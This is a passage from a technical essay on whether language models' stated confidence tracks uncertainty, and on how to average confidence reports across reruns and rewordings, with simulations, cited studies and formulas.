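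Even with good settings, they see no explanation of why the distribution of replies should reveal a credence. They also point out that token probabilities differ between "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", so any rule that derives a credence from one prompt favours that prompt arbitrarily. Averaging stated confidence over reruns of a single wording has the same problem. They say pooling several wordings might help but would need its own theoretical justification.

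Part of that justification could be empirical. If the average over wordings predicts accuracy and behaviour better than reports from any single wording, that is a reason to think it measures something the wordings share. This would not prove that the average measures a mental state, but tracking uncertainty doesn't require one. As Keeling and Street acknowledge, calibrated estimates can be useful whether or not they reflect credences, and a model could achieve calibration by imitating a well-calibrated person. A user deciding whether to check an answer needs an estimate that depends on how likely the answer is to be right, even if the model doesn't believe the estimate.

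### Why stability proves no more

The stability of a model's stated confidence doesn't show whether the model tracks uncertainty. Xia and colleagues used a simulation of 100,000 questions, with ten answers each, to demonstrate that confidence can be stable without tracking uncertainty. Every question had a difficulty d, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each answer was right with probability 1 − d. Four simulated reporters stated their confidence in the answers. Stability (for answers with the same meaning) and sensitivity (for answers with different meanings) are the measures that Xia and colleagues applied to real models.

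| What the reporter states | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The chance of success on the question, 1 − d | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 100% with probability 1 − d, otherwise 0% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 100% if the answer is right, 0% if it is wrong | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

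The reporter that always states 50% has zero calibration error and perfect stability, but it gives the easiest and hardest questions the same confidence.

The reporter that states 1 − d also has a sensitivity of zero, because its confidence doesn't depend on the answers. But that confidence reflects exactly how hard each question is, so low sensitivity doesn't rule out tracking either. It shows only that the reporter's confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones to the same question.

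The random reporter is a counterexample to the original argument. It is the least stable of the four and has the worst calibration error, since its confidence jumps between 0% and 100% on a single question. Yet it assigns 100% confidence to two-thirds of the right answers and only one-third of the wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. Its confidence on each question would average 1 − d over many reports, and using that average would raise its AUROC to 0.83. The jumps in this simulation happen between runs, but the result would be the same if each new wording triggered a new random draw.

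### Tests that could decide

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein, as summarised in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, argue that attributing beliefs to a model should depend on accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use instead of a single verbal report. Tests of whether a model tracks uncertainty can likewise examine what its confidence correlates with, as well as whether it stays the same when a question is repeated or reworded.

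Xia and colleagues found a wording effect of 8.7 points when they reworded the request for confidence. How much this matters depends on how widely typical confidence varies between items. If its standard deviation is 20 points, differences between items make up 84% of the combined variance. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, the share is 25%, and the wording matters more than the question does. If typical confidence is the same for every item, it can't track differences between them. But a large spread doesn't prove tracking, because confidence might depend on the length or topic of the question. The investigator also has to check that confidence, averaged over wordings, is higher for items the model gets right.

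**Accuracy on the wordings where confidence falls.** For own-answer confidence, the investigator can compare shifts in confidence with shifts in accuracy within each item:

slope = Σ (c_iw − c_i)(a_iw − a_i) / Σ (c_iw − c_i)²

c_iw is the mean confidence over runs of item i in wording w, a_iw is the share of those runs that were right, and c_i and a_i are the item's averages over all wordings. Suppose confidence is 90% in one wording and 80% in another. If accuracy is 85% in the first and 76% in the second, the slope is 0.9, and the shift in confidence is almost entirely warranted. If accuracy is 85% in both, the slope is 0, and the shift is an error. Random variation in confidence between reruns pulls the slope towards 0, so the test needs many reruns of each wording.

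The experiments on rewording did not measure this slope. Xia and colleagues' robustness score excludes the wordings that changed the answer, while Bao and colleagues compared the answers to seven rewordings but not the confidence stated for them. Their results do suggest that instability can be a sign of uncertainty. The link between varying answers and hard problems held even among problems a given model had solved (average rank correlations of 0.42 and 0.55 on the two sets of competition problems). If stated confidence behaves the same way, a large wording effect on an item would be a reason to think the item is hard for the model, which is almost the opposite of the original argument's conclusion.

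**Meaningful changes against harmless ones.** Confidence that tracks uncertainty should move more when the meaning changes than when only the words do:

ratio = average shift after a change of meaning / average shift after a paraphrase

A model's probability for "at least 4.0%" should fall sharply when the threshold becomes 8.0%, and stay the same when the wording becomes "4.0% or higher". Dividing the average shift after changes in meaning by the average shift after rewording gives a ratio, and a ratio near 1 would suggest that the model responds to both kinds of change alike. The direction of the shifts also has to be checked, because a model that raises its probability when the threshold doubles may still have a high ratio. Random variation between reruns adds to both averages and pulls the ratio towards 1, so the investigator has to estimate and remove it.

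Dixon ran a test of this kind on two models, using text based on US economic data and simulated cases with known probabilities. Dixon calculated confidence estimates from the probabilities of whole phrases and then calibrated them. These estimates were largely stable under paraphrase and responded appropriately when the evidence changed, although the order of the evidence still mattered. They also did better than the numerical confidence the same models wrote. This is evidence that the models' outputs contain usable information about uncertainty and that some of it is missing from their written numbers.

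*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) gives a mixed result. Confidence was high, as it should be, when the prompt contained evidence that matched the question, and low when the evidence was irrelevant. Irrelevant evidence should not change confidence, so low confidence is the right response only if the model already had little basis for an answer.

### Whether confidence predicts behaviour

If a model's confidence reflects uncertainty that it can use, the model should abstain more often when its confidence is low. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and models from DeepSeek and Qwen, using 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered without the option to abstain. They measured its confidence from the token probability of the chosen option, and also by showing the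 model its answer and asking it to pick one of ten levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Then they asked the same questions again with the option to abstain.

The causal evidence concerns the token-based measure. Kumaran and colleagues took the average difference between Gemma's internal activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added it to or subtracted it from the activations while Gemma worked on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest shift towards high confidence. They attributed 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision.

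In that experiment, they defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The intervention may therefore have changed the abstention rate partly by making the model more or less likely to abstain regardless of its confidence in the answer.

Stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models even after Kumaran and colleagues accounted for the token-based measure, question difficulty and other features of the question. It did so even though it was worse than the token-based measure at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence is therefore correlated with something that is relevant to the model's choices and that token probabilities miss. But this evidence is only correlational. Kumaran and colleagues did not manipulate stated confidence, so some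 other factor could affect both what the model states and whether it abstains.

They also found that Gemma's activations just before it answered could predict 39% of the variance in its stated confidence and 58% of the variance in its token-based confidence. They describe both measures as "lossy readouts" of a richer internal state, which fits the reply about distorted reports. But that state seems to contain little information about whether an answer is right, since the activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of at most 0.59.

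Wording also affects the abstention test. When Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, the prompt they used for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They generated 20 paraphrases and used the most effective one. With 13 of the 20, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. A model that fails the abstention test under a single prompt may therefore just not have followed the instruction.

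### Evidence that stated confidence tracks little

The main opposing evidence comes from Ghosh and colleagues. In the five small Qwen2.5 models they tested, stated confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.086 with the output of a probe that reads the model's internal state. Stated confidence was also unrelated to whether the models chose to answer or pass.

Ghosh and colleagues trained the probe to predict whether the model's own sampled answers would disagree, so the correlation of 0.086 doesn't measure how well stated confidence predicts right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. By that standard, 0.086 is a poor result, though a model could meet the standard while giving the same false answer every time.

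The correlation also depends heavily on how Ghosh and colleagues processed the data. It rose to 0.83 when they recalibrated the signals separately for each combination of model and task. They attribute most of that rise to differences in difficulty between the combinations, so the higher figure doesn't show that stated confidence and the probe agree about individual questions.

A more direct comparison used 842 questions for which all the signals were available. The models were right on 28% of them, so the variance in correctness was 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20. Ghosh and colleagues grouped the questions by each signal separately, and the table shows how much of this variance each signal accounted for.

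| Signal | Variance accounted for | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated stated confidence | 0.032 | 16% |
| Internal probe | 0.052 | 25% |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.064 | 31% |

Stated confidence carried about half as much information as agreement among answers. Some of the 16% for stated confidence may come from the recalibration, which can assign lower confidence to a hard task regardless of what the model said about each question. These models' stated confidence may therefore track very little of their uncertainty.

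One difference between the two studies is the size of their models. Ghosh and colleagues' largest model had 7 billion parameters, while the smallest that Kumaran and colleagues are known to have tested had 27 billion. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give some reason to think that capability matters. They used a model's outputs to infer a single hidden quantity, which they interpret as a degree of belief, and then used that quantity to predict the model's responses to new prompts. Their predictions were generally better for more capable models, and they conclude that highly capable models are usefully described as having beliefs. This is some evidence that a model's responses to different prompts depend on a common state. It doesn't show that the confidence a highly capable model states is accurate or stays the same when the wording changes.

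### Four combinations of stability and discrimination

A model can track uncertainty without tracking it well enough for a given use. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model was wrong 25% of the time and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing the error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers meant also withholding 52% of the correct ones. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, about 28% of the correct answers had to be withheld.

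In the table, "discriminates" means that confidence, averaged over several wordings, is higher for items the model tends to get right.

| Stated confidence | Example | What one may infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and discriminates | Always states the chance of success on the question | It tracks how likely the model is to be right, and one wording is enough to show this | Whether it is calibrated, and whether it can tell apart different answers to one question |
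| Stable but doesn't discriminate | Always states 50% | It doesn't help identify wrong answers, and its consistency is no reason to trust it | Whether token probabilities or internal states carry information that the reports leave out |
| Unstable but discriminates | States 0% or 100% at random, with 100% more often on easier questions | It tracks uncertainty, but the wording or chance adds error to each report | How many wordings the average needs, and whether shifts in confidence match shifts in accuracy |
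| Unstable and doesn't discriminate | States a number that depends only on the wording | The reports give no evidence of tracking, and with enough items and wordings this becomes evidence that they track little or nothing | Whether the model has a usable internal signal that its reports fail to convey |

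## Combining several reports into one estimate

Someone who has collected a dozen reports on one item may want to know what confidence the model typically states, how likely the claim is to be true, or what a single user would see. How they should treat the reports depends on which of these they want to know.

A model's typical confidence is the average of its reports over the wordings people might use, and it may not be accurate. The best prediction is the figure that predicts outcomes most accurately, even if a correction moves it far from anything the model wrote. Reports should not be averaged to describe what one user would see, because that user asks once and gets one report. Suppose four runs give 60%, 80%, 95% and 99%, and users act only on confidence of at least 90%. Half of them would act, but someone who saw only the mean of 83.5% would conclude that none would.

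### Mean, median and log-odds

The usual ways of averaging give different results for these four reports:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.60 + 0.80 + 0.95 + 0.99) / 4 | 0.835 |
| Median | (0.80 + 0.95) / 2 | 0.875 |
| Mean of log-odds | (0.41 + 1.39 + 2.94 + 4.60) / 4 ≈ 2.33, converted back | 0.912 |

The log-odds average is the highest because the step from 95% to 99% is large on that scale. Steps near zero are also large, so reports of 10% and 0.1% have a mean of about 5% but a log-odds average of about 1%. Ariely and colleagues suggest that averaging log-odds may be better for very rare events, but they didn't test this.

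The mean has a guarantee that follows from the definition of the Brier score:

average Brier score of the reports = Brier score of their mean + variance of the reports

The four reports have a variance of 0.023, so their mean scores 0.023 better than the reports do on average, whether the claim is true or false. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) cites the general form of this result from the theory of model ensembles. Averaging the log-odds doesn't guarantee an improvement. If the claim is false, the log-odds average scores 0.83, which is worse than the reports' average score of 0.72. Its expected score is better than the mean's only if the claim's true probability is above about 87%.

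The median is useful when a few reports are clearly wrong, such as a 0% from a run in which the model misread the request. But many models give only a few distinct values, and the median then discards information. If one of ten 95% reports changes to 70%, the median stays at 95%, while the mean falls to 92.5% and so reflects the less confident report.

The choice of averaging method often makes little difference. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system, gives a Brier score of 0.1140 for the mean of ten forecasts and 0.1142 for the mean without the highest and lowest. The median did about as well, and all three were much better than a single forecast. Ariely and colleagues found essentially the same results with the mean and the log-odds average. Rules learned from data may do better when the forecasts come from different models. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites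 a study of fifteen language models in which learned rules outperformed the classical averages.

### Reports of 0% and 100%

A report of 100% has infinite log-odds, so it makes the log-odds average 100% unless another report is 0%, in which case the average is undefined. Researchers therefore replace extreme values with less extreme ones, but they use different limits. Ariely and colleagues changed 100% to 98%, and Potash lowered everything above 99% to 99%. For analyses other than averaging, Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 99.5%, and *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) used 99.9999%.

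The limit can matter more than the reports. Suppose the last of the four reports is 100% instead of 99%:

| Upper limit | Log-odds average of 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% |
|---|---|
| 98% | 89.6% |
| 99% | 91.2% |
| 99.5% | 92.5% |
| 99.9999% | 99.0% |

With the loosest limit, changing one run's answer to "100" moves the combined estimate from moderate confidence to near certainty. The same change raises the mean only from 83.5% to 83.75% and leaves the median unchanged. The mean is therefore the safer default for models that often write 0% or 100%.

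### Average within each wording first

Suppose wording A averages 90% over eight runs and wording B averages 70% over two. Pooling all ten reports gives 86%, but only because A happened to run more often. Averaging each wording first and then averaging the wordings gives 80%:

estimate = (1/V) × Σ_w (mean of the reports under wording w)

A should get little extra weight for its extra runs when most of the error comes from the wording rather than from rerun noise, as in the worked grid.

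Equal weights suit an investigator who has no reason to favour any wording. If 80% of users in the logs write something like wording A, A should have 80% of the weight, however many times the investigator ran it.

Asking for several estimates in one reply takes less compute than rerunning the question, but the estimates aren't independent, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context. Jhang had models give five estimates of a probability, with or without a weight for each. Asking for weights increased the average error on problems with a known answer by 2.75 percentage points, whereas using the weights instead of a plain mean changed it by only about 0.05 points. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, averaging five weighted estimates from one reply made answers of 0% and 100% less common in all 15 configurations tested. In most of them, the averages also moved less than single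 estimates when the model received new evidence.

### Shared and separate information

How much an average improves on its parts depends on why the reports differ. Thomas Wallsten and colleagues proposed a theory of this in 1997, which Ariely and colleagues restated and tested. It extends the error model behind noise-driven overconfidence to several judges. Each judge j has a base confidence X_j, a random error E_j and a rule g_j for turning them into a number:

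separate bases: report_j = g_j(X_j, E_j)

shared basis: report_j = g_j(X, E_j)

When the reports rest on the same information, they differ only because of random error and how each judge uses the scale. Averaging many of them removes the random error and converges on a fixed value for each item. That value may be better calibrated than a single report, but this isn't guaranteed. Discrimination usually improves a little, but the shared information limits it.

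Averaging has a much larger effect when the judges have separate base confidences. The theory assumes that these are independent once the truth is fixed, so among true statements, one judge's confidence doesn't help predict another's. Under this and some technical assumptions, the average of many judges approaches a fixed value above 50% for true statements and a value equally far below 50% for false ones. If those values are 70% and 30%, a statement with an average of 70% is almost certainly true, so the average separates true statements from false ones perfectly but is badly underconfident.

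Averaging two judges' reports can give too low an estimate when the judges have separate evidence. Suppose a claim starts at 50%, and each judge's evidence alone justifies 80%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 4, so together they give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. The average of the reports is still 80%, which would be right if both judges had read the same evidence.

Ariely and colleagues tested the prediction for judgments with separate bases on answers from 60 Swedish students to randomly chosen questions about countries, such as which of two has the larger population. For single judgments, 82% fell on the correct side of 50%. When the judgments of all 60 students were averaged, 95% did. Calibration got worse because the averages were underconfident, and the average squared gap between confidence and frequency rose from 0.009 to 0.056. The predicted pattern appeared even though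 the students' judgments weren't independent. The average correlation between two students' judgments was 0.40.

The skeleton task tested the prediction for estimates with a shared basis, because everyone had the same training and saw the same bone densities. Averaging 20 people's estimates brought them close to the true probabilities. The distance between the average estimates for men's and women's skeletons rose only from 0.95 to 0.99 standard deviations. In the country questions, averaging 20 people's estimates raised the corresponding distance between true and false statements from 1.35 to 2.13. Another measure of discrimination showed a larger gain in the skeleton task.

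### One person twice or two people once

In the experiment on American cities, Ariely and colleagues also compared averaging one person's two judgments of a statement with averaging one judgment from each of two people:

| Estimate | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration index (lower is better) | Distance between true and false statements (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judgment | 0.252 | 0.040 | 0.67 |
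| Same person twice | 0.250 | 0.047 | 0.66 |
| Two people | 0.234 | 0.034 | 0.73 |

Averaging judgments from two people improved accuracy, but averaging repeated judgments from one person hardly did. This is surprising because the correlations were similar, at 0.66 between one person's repeated judgments and 0.57 between two people's. Ariely and colleagues suggest that averaging only two judgments correlated at 0.66 may have too small an effect to notice. They also suggest that the similar correlations may hide a difference, since averaging one person's judgments can only remove error, while a second person also brings other knowledge. Participants may also have remembered their first answers, which would make repetition look less useful than it is. Jhang cites other human studies in which averaging one person's estimates did improve accuracy.

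In the same experiment, the averaged estimates of up to 64 people were almost perfectly calibrated rather than underconfident. Individuals had been overconfident, and averaging pushed the estimates towards underconfidence by roughly the same amount. Good calibration after averaging can therefore occur because two opposite errors happen to cancel, and adding more judges or changing the questions could make calibration worse.

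### Which case reruns and rewordings resemble

Rerunning the same model on the same prompt is close to the case where all the reports rest on the same information, because the reports differ mainly by chance. But a reasoning model may try another method in a new run, and an agent may find other documents, so those runs add some separate information.

Rewording a question gives the model no new evidence, but it may draw out knowledge that the original wording did not. For example, a question about "aspirin" might draw out facts that the same question about "acetylsalicylic acid" did not. Replacing "how likely is it that" with "what is the probability that" is unlikely to have this effect.

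An investigator can test whether a second wording adds information by correlating the confidence reported under the two wordings, separately for events that happened and events that didn't. A correlation near 1 in both groups means the second wording adds little. A low correlation could mean separate information or just noise, so the investigator needs to compare it with the correlation between reruns of one wording.

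Other models are a more promising source of separate information, although *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* found that the strongest off-the-shelf models made highly correlated forecasts. Still, when it tested every valid way of dividing up to five samples among the available models, drawing them all from the best model was not optimal. Grok 4 ranked third in individual accuracy, but it was the hardest to replace in the best combination because its forecasts were less correlated with the others'.

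### Pushing averages towards 0 or 1

If averaging separate information makes forecasts underconfident, the remedy is to push the average away from 50%. A common way of doing this, called Platt scaling, works in log-odds:

adjusted log-odds = a × (log-odds of the average) + b

A value of a above 1 pushes probabilities away from 50%, a value below 1 pulls them towards it, and b shifts them all up or down. With a = √3 and b = 0, 60% becomes 67% and 80% becomes 92%.

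Ariely and colleagues advise treating an event's probability as considerably more extreme than the judges' average estimate if their information overlaps only mildly, and as close to the average if it overlaps heavily. Reruns of one prompt overlap heavily, so the theory gives no reason to make their average more extreme. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion about human forecasters. Methods that treat disagreement as measurement error did relatively well when forecasters had little private information, but fell behind when some had useful private information.

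The model's own bias matters too, and the evidence on language models is mixed. *AIA Forecaster* reports that Platt scaling improved its averaged forecasts enough to match expert human forecasters. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), pushing averages outwards with a fixed a = √3 worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542 and raised the measured inconsistency between events and their negations by 61%. The right correction can differ even between question sets. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. Pushing all its forecasts outwards would therefore help on the DBnomics questions but do harm on the Polymarket ones.

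It is therefore safer to estimate a and b from questions with known outcomes and test them on other questions. Each data point used for fitting should average as many runs and wordings as the user will average. A correction fitted to single reports also corrects for rerun noise, so applying it to averages over many reruns could make them underconfident.

Even a well-fitted correction does little to improve discrimination, because the adjusted probabilities stay in their original order if the slope a is positive. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling within each subject area cut a measure of calibration error by a factor of 5 to 11 for four models without special training, but changed no model's AUROC by more than 0.003.

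Choosing a different average can have the same effect as adjusting the estimate. For the four reports at the start, the log-odds average equals the mean adjusted with a = 1.44. If log-odds averaging beats the mean in a study, the investigator should check whether a fitted correction to the mean does just as well.

### When the answers differ

Before averaging a model's confidence in its own answers, the investigator has to group equivalent answers, as when measuring rerun noise. Treating "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra" as different answers would make the model look less consistent than it is.

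Suppose three runs name Canberra with confidences of 90%, 80% and 90%, and two name Sydney with 60% and 70%. There are several ways to score Canberra, the majority answer:

| Method | Calculation | Score for Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in the majority answer | (90 + 80 + 90) / 3 | 87% |
| Agreement rate | 3 / 5 | 60% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | (90 + 80 + 90) / (90 + 80 + 90 + 60 + 70) | 67% |
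| Equal mixture of average confidence and agreement | (87 + 60) / 2 | 73% |

The average of 87% excludes the two runs in which the model answered Sydney. In those runs, the probability of Canberra was at most 40% and 30%, so the model's average probability for Canberra over all five runs is at most (90 + 80 + 90 + 40 + 30)/5 = 66%. If the probability of Canberra was zero in both Sydney runs, the average is 52%. Anyone who wants an average probability can use this range instead of 87%, or ask for the probability of Canberra directly in every run.

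The confidence-weighted vote, which Hobelsberger and colleagues used, depends only on the relative sizes of the confidences. If all five runs named Canberra with only 50% confidence, the vote would still give Canberra 100%, while the mixture would give it 75%. The four scores are not necessarily calibrated probabilities, but they may rank answers well.

### How much extra samples help

Published tests of these scores come mostly from reruns of a single prompt. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. They generated ten samples per question, repeatedly drew smaller sets from them, and measured how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the average AUROC:

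| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Equal mixture | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Equal mixture | 5 | 0.868 | 0.815 | 0.764 |
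| Equal mixture | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining the agreement rate with stated confidence worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. With two samples, the agreement rate can only be 50% or 100%, so many questions tie, and stated confidence can separate them. Agreement can also expose doubtful answers to which the model gave high confidence. The exact weights made little difference as long as both signals had some weight. As the number of samples grew, the two signals became more correlated, and each extra sample improved the combined estimate less.

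Results vary within these averages. A third of the mathematics average comes from a set of only 60 competition problems, where the mixture gained most. On the two larger mathematics sets, going from one stated confidence to a two-sample mixture raised the AUROC from 0.787 to 0.855 and from 0.687 to 0.777. On law questions, eight samples of stated confidence reached only 0.594, while agreement reached 0.668. Del and colleagues did not measure calibration, so a mixture score of 80% in their study can't be read as an 80% chance of being right.

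Hobelsberger and colleagues compared single confidence reports with confidence-weighted votes over five separate runs of a small Llama model, and also measured calibration. Voting raised the AUROC from 0.573 to 0.746 on a reading-comprehension test and from 0.548 to 0.736 on grade-school mathematics, but lowered it by 0.01 on both yes-or-no questions and trivia. Their calibration figures for mathematics are hard to interpret because the reported expected calibration error (ECE) with five runs is 0.145, while the average confidence of 47% and accuracy of 78% imply at least 0.31.

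### Pooling over paraphrases

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Confidence Calibration for Large Language Models*, tested whether sampled answers are more useful when they come from several wordings of a question. They trained a small network to predict whether an answer was correct based on its similarity to the model's other answers to the same question. One version used 30 answers to the original wording, while the other used 30 answers divided among GPT-4's rephrasings.

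The results were almost the same. Across two models and four sets of questions, spreading the samples changed the AUROC by at most 0.011 and the ECE by at most 0.004, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. This suggests that paraphrases of a question provide about as much information as reruns, which fits the shared-basis case. The evidence is indirect because the method pools answers rather than stated confidence. Both models are also small and old.

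Song and colleagues ran each of several paraphrases more than once on GPT-3.5-Turbo and computed a score from how the answers varied. Leaving out the reruns lowered the score's AUROC from 0.780 to 0.604 on MMLU and from 0.788 to 0.743 on TriviaQA. The version without reruns also made fewer calls to the model, so the comparison doesn't show whether a rerun helps more than another paraphrase.

Even if paraphrases discriminate no better than reruns, estimating typical confidence still requires them, because a single wording may shift the whole average.

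### What averaging cannot repair

Averaging can't correct an error that all the runs share. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in every run with 95% confidence, the average confidence is 95% and the agreement rate is 100%. Hobelsberger et al. and Li et al. both acknowledge that a consistently repeated wrong answer looks just like a right one.

The same applies to persistent overconfidence, which needs recalibration, and to persistent contradictions among a model's probabilities, such as those Potash measured. When every item has the same average confidence, agreement among the answers may still provide a way to rank the items.

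Averaging also does not help when rewording changes the question. The average of the confidence reported for "12 rolls each" and "12 rolls in all" is not an estimate for either question.

### What to publish beside the average

An average of 50% could come from a model that always states 50% or from one that alternates between 0% and 100%, so readers need a few more figures to tell them apart. The table uses the worked grid of three wordings with four runs each, in which wording A gave two right answers, B gave four and C gave none. It assumes that all the wrong runs gave the same wrong answer.

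| Figure | Value in the grid | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 80% | What the model typically states |
| Spread between reruns | Standard deviation of 4.1 points | How far a second run of one prompt may differ |
| Spread between wordings | Standard deviation of 9.8 points, after removing rerun noise | How far a rephrased question may move the confidence |
| Worst wording | C, with 70% confidence and no right answers | How badly the confidence can mislead a user with an unlucky phrasing |
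| Answer changes within a wording | 4 of 18 pairs of runs (22%) | How often rerunning a prompt changes the answer |
| Answer changes between wordings | 32 of 48 pairs of runs (67%) | How often rewording changes it |

The worst wording here is the one with the largest gap between confidence and accuracy, even though its confidence is the lowest of the three. In a real study, the investigator would calculate that gap over many items. Picking the worst of many wordings exaggerates how bad it is. If 20 wordings are equally good and each measured gap has a standard error of 3 points, the worst will look about 5.6 points worse than average by chance. Choosing the worst wording on half the items and measuring its gap on the other half avoids this.

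Answers change three times as often between wordings as within them, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, although one question is too few to be sure. Because the answers differ, the investigator should also report the spread of confidence within and between wordings separately for each answer. To reproduce the average, readers will need the averaging rule, any limit placed on 0% and 100%, the number of runs per wording and the share of replies with no readable confidence.
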